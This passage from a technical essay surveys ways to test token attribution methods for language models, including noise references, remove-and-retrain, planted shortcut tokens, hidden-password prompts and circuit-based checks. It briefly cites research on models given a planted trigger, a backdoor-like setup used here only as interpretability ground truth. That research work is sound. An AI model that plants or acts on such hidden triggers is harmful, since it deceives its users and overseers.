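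Counterfactuals also take a lot of work, because someone has to fine-tune an editor for each dataset. The editor can then change the answer without altering what the model mainly relied on. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested the approach only on classification. Editing toward a different answer also adds new evidence for that answer, so the test measures something other than the effect of losing a token.

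### Training the model for altered inputs

Alternatively, an evaluator could fine-tune the model on texts with random masks or noisy embeddings, so that altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar, and then build the reference from the fine-tuned version. This needs only one training run, but the reference then describes the fine-tuned model rather than the original. Garg and Beck's experiment showed that such training can greatly change how a model responds to damaged inputs.

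A stricter approach, remove and retrain (ROAR), tests an attribution method on a whole dataset. The evaluator removes from every text the tokens that the method ranks highest, trains a new model on what remains, and checks whether this model does worse than one trained after random removal. If it does, the method has found useful information, and unfamiliar inputs can't explain the result.

Redundant words can make this test unreliable. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example of a review that calls a film great and then adds that the writer really liked it. A model retrained without "great" can still tell from "liked" that the review is positive. Their solution, Recursive ROAR, removes 10% of the tokens, retrains the model, recalculates the attributions and repeats. Once "great" is gone, "liked" should rank highest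 and be removed next.

Madsen and colleagues applied Recursive ROAR to eight datasets and two kinds of model, and no attribution method was consistently best. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as simple gradients but were rarely worth it. Recursive ROAR requires training a new model at every step, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to use with large language models.

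In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) find a more basic flaw in ROAR. A feature can get a negative score because it supports another answer more strongly, even though it still carries information about the right one. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so these negative features stay and the retrained model learns to use them. With 90% of each image removed, three gradient-based methods all did worse than random removal on three small image datasets.

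They propose keeping the highest-ranked features and removing the rest. They also retrain only the model's final layer, on 10% of the data and for 10% of the usual number of passes through it, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining. With these changes, integrated gradients came first on all three datasets. But integrated gradients did little better than random for one transformer model in a larger test with ImageNet photographs.

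Cai and colleagues treat the success of integrated gradients as evidence that the new test works, because theory predicts that this method should do best. In doing so, they assume part of what the test is supposed to establish. Their version of integrated gradients also uses the test's value for missing pixels as its baseline, which may give it an advantage. They tested only image classifiers, so we don't know how well the approach would work for text.

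An evaluator could apply the faster version to a noise reference by keeping each text's top K tokens and retraining the final layer. This would show whether the reference finds useful tokens across a dataset, but not whether the top K is right for a particular prompt. The retrained layer could still learn to use words that the original model ignored.

### Checking a ranking at several noise levels

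For most evaluators, the practical option is to rebuild the reference at several noise scales and once more with token replacement. Suppose the main reference for the LeBron James prompt uses noise of one standard deviation. Invented results for the other versions might be:

| Version | Top 3 | Overlap with main reference |
|---|---|---|
| Main reference (1 standard deviation) | LeBron, James, sport | – |
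| Weak noise (0.3) | LeBron, James, sport | 1.00 |
| Strong noise (3) | LeBron, James, of | 0.67 |
| Token replacement | LeBron, sport, plays | 0.67 |

With ten draws or replacements per token, the four versions take 281 passes in total, compared with 71 for the main reference alone. The evaluator should compare these overlaps with the reliability ceiling. If two copies of the main reference almost always share the same top 3, an overlap of 0.67 reflects the change of method rather than random variation.

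Here "LeBron" is in every top 3, so its place there doesn't depend on the type of disturbance. "Of" appears only with strong noise, which suggests disruption at the position where the model makes its prediction. "James" drops out only with replacement. Noise may have exaggerated its importance, or the replacement surnames may have made little difference next to "LeBron". Reading the replaced prompts would help to tell which explanation is right.

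The size of the scores at each noise level is also worth reporting. If weak noise changes the log-probability by no more than its random variation, the ranking at that level has no value, even if it matches the rankings at other levels. If the scores rise suddenly between two levels, the prompt may have been on a plateau, and the evaluator should test levels in between.

Calculating every method's top-K overlap with each of the four references shows whether a comparison of attribution methods depends on an arbitrary setting. If method A beats method B with noise but loses with token replacement, the reference can't establish which is better. Agreement between all four versions would not rule out errors they share, such as low scores for redundant words, because each version changes one token at a time.

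## Does the reference agree with known answers where these can be planted?

No published study appears to have compared a noise reference with planted answers, so we don't know how well they agree. The closest evidence comes from tests of gradient length, which weak noise measures when the evaluator ignores the direction of the change. Gradient length seems to find planted words in small classifiers, but in long prompts its scores for relevant words are only slightly higher than for irrelevant ones.

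### Planting a shortcut in the training data

To plant a ground truth, a researcher chooses which tokens should matter, then builds data in which only those tokens reveal the answer. A model that answers correctly must be using them.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a protocol for text classifiers. They started with ordinary datasets, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, and added two new tokens, #0 and #1, to the vocabulary. They copied some of the reviews, inserted one of the tokens at a random position in each copy, and set the label to match the token, whatever the review said. Adding these copies made the dataset 20% larger. A model trained on it can learn to judge ordinary reviews by their content and the altered copies by the inserted token.

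The researchers also planted shortcuts that need two tokens. In one version, #0 or #1 determines the label only if another special token is present. In the other, both tokens appear and their order determines the label. For these versions, they also put one of the special tokens alone into some ordinary reviews without changing the label, so that its presence would not make a text unusual.

Before testing any attribution method, Bastings and colleagues checked that the models used the shortcuts. They built test sets in which every text contained a shortcut. Models trained with the shortcut got at least 99.7% of these texts right, while models trained on the original data got 50%. The labels in these test sets don't depend on what the texts otherwise say, so only the shortcut can explain the near-perfect accuracy.

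This check is less conclusive for shortcuts with two tokens. Every text in the ordered-pair test set contains both #0 and #1, so a model that used only the first would also get 100%. The ordinary reviews with a single special token should discourage this during training, but the test accuracy can't confirm that they did. A stricter check would remove one token of the pair at a time and test whether the model then classifies the review by its content.

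Bastings and colleagues scored each attribution method by its precision:

$$\text{precision@}k=\frac{|T_k^{\text{method}}\cap T^{\text{planted}}|}{k}$$

Here k is the number of planted tokens, and the final score is the average over all texts. This score is top-K overlap with the planted tokens in place of the noise reference's top K. The researchers also recorded how far down the ranking they had to go to find every planted token. If a method ranks the two planted tokens first and fifth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 5.

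"Will You Find These Shortcuts?" tested four classes of method on BERT and on an LSTM, an older kind of network: gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LIME. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. That method was presumably gradient length, the simplest of the four. If so, a reference built with weak noise should also find these shortcuts in BERT.

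Stronger noise might give the shortcut token a low score even though the model relied on it, because the shortcut agrees with the review's content in about half of the marked texts. If noise hides #1 in a positive review, the model can still predict "positive" from the rest of the text. Bastings and colleagues also ran their tests with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label and got very similar results, but they did not test a noise method. Tests of noise methods should use these contradictory shortcuts.

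Researchers still use planted shortcuts, but the results need careful interpretation. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) studies how shortcuts change a model's attention and builds a new attribution method from the attention heads involved. A method built this way may be better at finding planted shortcuts than at explaining ordinary predictions.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies language models with a planted trigger that makes them continue a text in French. It reports that an internal feature can have a high attribution score because it helps produce French, even if changing it doesn't control the trigger's effect. The finding concerns features inside the model, not input tokens, but it shows a general limit of planting, which is that researchers know the trigger matters without knowing that everything else is irrelevant.

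### A password hidden in a long text

In the largest recent test, *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a short message in a long, unrelated text and assumed that everything else was irrelevant. The message gives "Yin" as the password for an invented place called Hagazin, and a question at the end of the prompt asks for it. A model can't know the password from its training, so if it answers "Yin", it must have used the message. They confirmed that the answer was correct before calculating any attributions.

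They counted three parts of the prompt as relevant: the opening instructions, the message and the question. They then measured the hit ratio, the share of the total attribution score that goes to these parts. They compared their own method, ABO, with six existing methods and a baseline that gives every token the same score. ABO searches for small increases in attention to individual tokens that make the answer more likely.

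The table shows their results for Mistral-7B. The last two columns, calculated from the reported shares, compare the average score of a relevant token with that of an irrelevant one:

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 1,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient length | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
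| Gradient × input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| TDD | 13.3% | 4.4% | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

At 10,000 tokens, every existing method assigned more than 90% of its total score to the irrelevant text. All six methods did the same on the other model tested at that length. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution becomes much less accurate as prompts get longer.

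The last two columns show that on Mistral, relevant tokens stood out more at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000 under every method. This suggests that the hit ratio still fell because about 72 relevant tokens shared the total score with nearly 10,000 others, each with a small score. A method could rank all 72 at the top and still give them only 5% of the total, so the hit ratio doesn't show whether the top K is right. The top K might well be wrong, since an example in the paper shows AT2 giving high scores to common words and punctuation in the irrelevant text, and a few such tokens could fill a top-5 list.

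Another experiment in the same paper tests the rankings more directly, by removing the lowest-scored tokens from long documents and asking models questions about what was left. With 90% of the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B answered 41.0% of the questions correctly when tokens were ranked by gradient length, compared with 3.6% for the equal-score baseline. Gradient length can thus produce a useful ranking even when most of its total score goes to irrelevant text. But AT2 reached 56.0% and ABO 65.1%, so a reference that ranked tokens by gradient length would probably miss some tokens that better methods find.

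### Is the surrounding text really irrelevant?

Zhang and colleagues assume that the surrounding text has no causal influence on the answer. A correct answer shows that the model used the message, but it doesn't show that the surrounding text had no effect. Suppose the model gives "Yin" a probability of 0.99 without the surrounding text and 0.70 with it. A faithful method should then give some of that text a negative score, because it lowered the answer's probability.

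When the researchers planted three messages with different passwords, the models consistently preferred the first. Position therefore affects which message a model uses, and since the surrounding text helps determine each message's position, that text may matter too. One could check this by deleting the surrounding text, or replacing it with another passage, and measuring how much the log-probability of "Yin" changes, which takes one extra run per prompt. If the change is close to zero, it is reasonable to assume that the surrounding text as a whole doesn't matter, although the effects of individual sentences could still be cancelling out.

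The hit ratio is also too generous, because a method that gave its entire score to the opening instructions would get 100% despite missing the password. A top-K test would do better to count only tokens that demonstrably determine the answer, such as "Yin".

### Distractor sentences and labelled evidence

Other datasets provide weaker known answers. LongRA consists of related word pairs separated by an unrelated sentence. In one example, the writer lands in Japan, mentions a dream about a grandmother, and then stays "in the capital", which the model should complete with "Tokyo". A good attribution should give high scores to "Japan" and "capital" and low scores to the words about the dream.

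*Noiser*'s test on LongRA may come closest to testing noise scores directly. The paper reports that, on country–capital pairs, its noise method gave the two key words more credit and the distractor less than the best competing methods did. This is encouraging because a noise reference uses almost the same calculation. But the comparison adds up scores over whole parts of the prompt, so it doesn't show which tokens were in the top K. The test also includes only prompts that the model completed correctly, and a correct completion doesn't prove that the distractor had no effect. Running each prompt again without the distractor would test this.

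Pramanik and colleagues built story-and-science items to test HETA. In one item, the passage says that photosynthesis mainly occurs in a plant's leaves, and the question asks where it takes place. Two other language models labeled the individual tokens in these items. Their labels agreed closely (a token-level F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect), but this doesn't show that the tested model used the same words.

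A capable model knows that photosynthesis happens in leaves and might answer correctly without reading the passage. The invented password avoids this problem. For the science questions, an evaluator could test the model without the passage and keep only the ones it gets wrong.

The scores on this dataset also lack a baseline from a method that scores every token equally. Attention rollout scored −0.44 on GPT-J on the main metric, which is the science passage's share of the attribution minus the story's. Equal scores would also give −0.44 if the story made up 72% of the text. Without this baseline, we can't tell whether attention rollout favored the story or the story was simply longer.

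### Expectations from a known circuit

For a few tasks, researchers have worked out much of the mechanism inside the model, which gives some expectations about which input tokens should matter. The best-known case is indirect object identification, the task from Zhang and Nanda's experiments in which GPT-2 small must predict that John gave the book to Mary. Earlier work traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, and others then suppress "John" as an answer.

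*Every Component Is a Lookup* uses this circuit to examine attribution methods. Normally, a name in the prompt makes the model more likely to predict that same name. If a method captures the suppression, it should give the second "John" much less credit for predicting "John". The paper compares this credit with that of a name in the same position in control prompts, where all three names are different:

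| Method | Name in control prompt | Second mention of a repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 54.5% | 2.1% |
| CP-LRP | 73.9% | 26.2% |
| Information Flow Routes | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| The paper's own method | 23.9% | 7.3% |

The figures are percentages of all the positive credit for predicting the name. Every method shows a drop, as expected from the circuit. But we can't tell from the circuit how large the drop should be, so we can't use it to determine which method is most accurate.

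The same prompts would be useful for testing a noise reference. Noise on the second "John" hides the main reason to prefer "Mary" over "John", so this token should rank high when the metric is the difference between the two names' logits. In the control prompts, the name in that position gives no reason to prefer one of the earlier names, so it should rank lower. If it ranks equally high in both sets of prompts, the noise is probably disrupting that position regardless of what the token means.

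Control prompts also help rule out false positives. In the paper, components in the model's first layer received high credit whether or not a name was repeated. A researcher who looked only at the original prompts could easily have mistaken them for part of the mechanism.

### Testing the evaluation metrics

Planted answers can also test the metrics that researchers use to grade attribution methods. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, did this with decision trees, which make each prediction by checking a series of individual features. They trained the trees on images of simple shapes and treated the pixels that a tree checked as the correct explanation. They then gave this explanation to four fidelity metrics, all of which change the image and observe the output:

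| Metric | Perfect score | Plain black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

No metric gave the explanation a perfect score. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current fidelity metrics are too unreliable for real use.

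That conclusion may be too strong. Region Perturbation is a form of AOPC, and Edin and colleagues showed with two linear models that a perfect explanation can score well below 1 on AOPC. The "correct" explanations are also questionable. A tree might check a pixel and reach the same prediction whatever the pixel's value, so the path shows which pixels the tree checked but not how much each one mattered.

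The difference between the two backgrounds is better evidence. The researchers chose the black background because blacking out part of such an image still leaves a normal-looking image, while doing so to a textured image is more likely to produce an off-distribution one. Three of the four metrics did much worse with textures. Region Perturbation did not, although the paper says that all four did. These results come from images, but they support the concern that unnatural inputs can cause a good explanation to score poorly on a perturbation test.

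For text, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, defined a measure called diagnosticity. It is the probability that a metric F prefers the more faithful of two explanations, u and v:

$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v \mid u\succ v)$$

Their motivation was that metrics can contradict each other. For one sentence from a film review, they compared four attribution methods by sufficiency and by the smallest share of top-ranked tokens whose removal changes the predicted label. Leave-one-out ranked first on sufficiency and last on the other metric, and LIME's ranks were the reverse.

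Since nobody knows which real explanation is more faithful, Chan and colleagues compare a real attribution method's output with random scores and assume that the real output is more faithful. They prove that if this assumption holds with a probability of at least 0.90 for each pair, the estimated diagnosticity is within 0.10 of the true value. Of the six metrics they tested, sufficiency and comprehensiveness had the highest diagnosticity and needed the fewest passes.

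Zhao and Aletras used diagnosticity to check their soft tests, and the average result was close to 50%. Results varied widely between datasets, so a metric that works on one can be worse than guessing on another. Soft comprehensiveness scored the real method higher 64.9% of the time for news articles but only 40.6% for reading-comprehension questions. Soft sufficiency did so 29.4% of the time for news articles and 56.0% for medical abstracts.

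With planted answers, an evaluator would not need to assume that real methods beat random ones. The evaluator could let u be a ranking that puts the planted tokens first and v a random ranking, then count how often u has the higher top-K overlap with the noise reference. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) applies a similar idea to natural-language explanations. It edits the model, which gives better grounds for saying which of two explanations is faithful.

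### A direct test of the noise reference

A direct test could use short prompts with arbitrary facts, such as:

"The red box holds a lamp. The blue box holds a spoon. The green box holds a coin. The white box holds a ring. The red box holds a"

The model should answer "lamp". It can't know this from training, and it needs at least "lamp" and the "red" in the final sentence to work it out. These are the planted tokens, so K = 2. The evaluator should leave the first "red" out of every ranking, because it's unclear whether the model needs it. If noise hides that token, the model may still identify the red box by elimination.

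The evaluator should confirm that each model relies on the planted tokens before adding any noise. Replacing "lamp" with "key" should change the answer to "key", and replacing the final "red" with "blue" should change it to "spoon". The evaluator should drop any prompt that fails either check. The other boxes may still influence the answer, which is acceptable because the test requires only that the planted tokens matter most.

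| Part of the test | Proposed choice |
|---|---|
| Models | Six current open-weight models, a small and a large one from each of three families, including Gemma |
| Prompts | 500 that pass both checks, with random colors, objects and order |
| Noise | 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 standard deviations of the model's token embeddings, with 20 draws each |
| Output change | Absolute change in the logit of the right object minus the average logit of the other three |
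| Baselines | Random ranking, last two tokens, rarest two tokens, gradient length, token replacement |

Gemma is on the list because it was the exception in earlier tests of activation plateaus, so weak noise may affect it differently. The logit difference is meant to favor tokens that help the model choose the right object over tokens that only show that an object comes next. If the final "a" still ranks near the top, noise is probably disrupting the position where the model makes its prediction.

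With 33 tokens per prompt, the four noise levels need 2,641 passes per prompt, or about 1.3 million per model for 500 prompts. The passes are short, so this should be manageable for all but the largest models. A random ranking would have an average overlap of about 0.06. The standard error of the average can't be much above 0.02, which is small enough to detect a serious failure.

A second set of prompts should state the relevant fact, "The red box holds a lamp," twice. The model must still get "lamp" from somewhere, so at least one of the word's two copies should be in the top 2. A reference that disturbs one token at a time may miss both. To confirm that the sentences are redundant, the evaluator can delete one at a time and check that the answer stays the same, then replace "lamp" with "key" in both and check that the answer changes.

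The evaluator should decide in advance which results would count against the reference. Reasonable criteria would be:

- **It misses easy answers.** The average overlap with the planted tokens is below 0.80 at every noise level. These prompts are so simple that a lower score would be hard to excuse.
- **It needs a different noise level for each model.** Nobody could then choose the right level for ordinary prompts, where no planted answer is available to guide the choice.
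- **It loses repeated facts.** Neither copy of "lamp" is in the top 2 for most of the prompts that state the fact twice. The reference would then be unsuitable for documents that repeat important information.
- **It grades other methods incorrectly.** The evaluator scores eight attribution methods twice, by their overlap with the planted tokens and by their overlap with the noise reference. The reference fails if it often reverses pairs of methods that the planted tokens clearly separate.

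The last criterion matters most because researchers would use the reference to compare methods. A reference could find both planted tokens in 85% of prompts and still favor gradient-based methods that make the same mistakes in the other 15%. If gradient length matches the planted tokens as well as the noise reference does, the reference may be accurate but has little practical value, since one backward pass could replace the 660 noisy passes it needs for each prompt.
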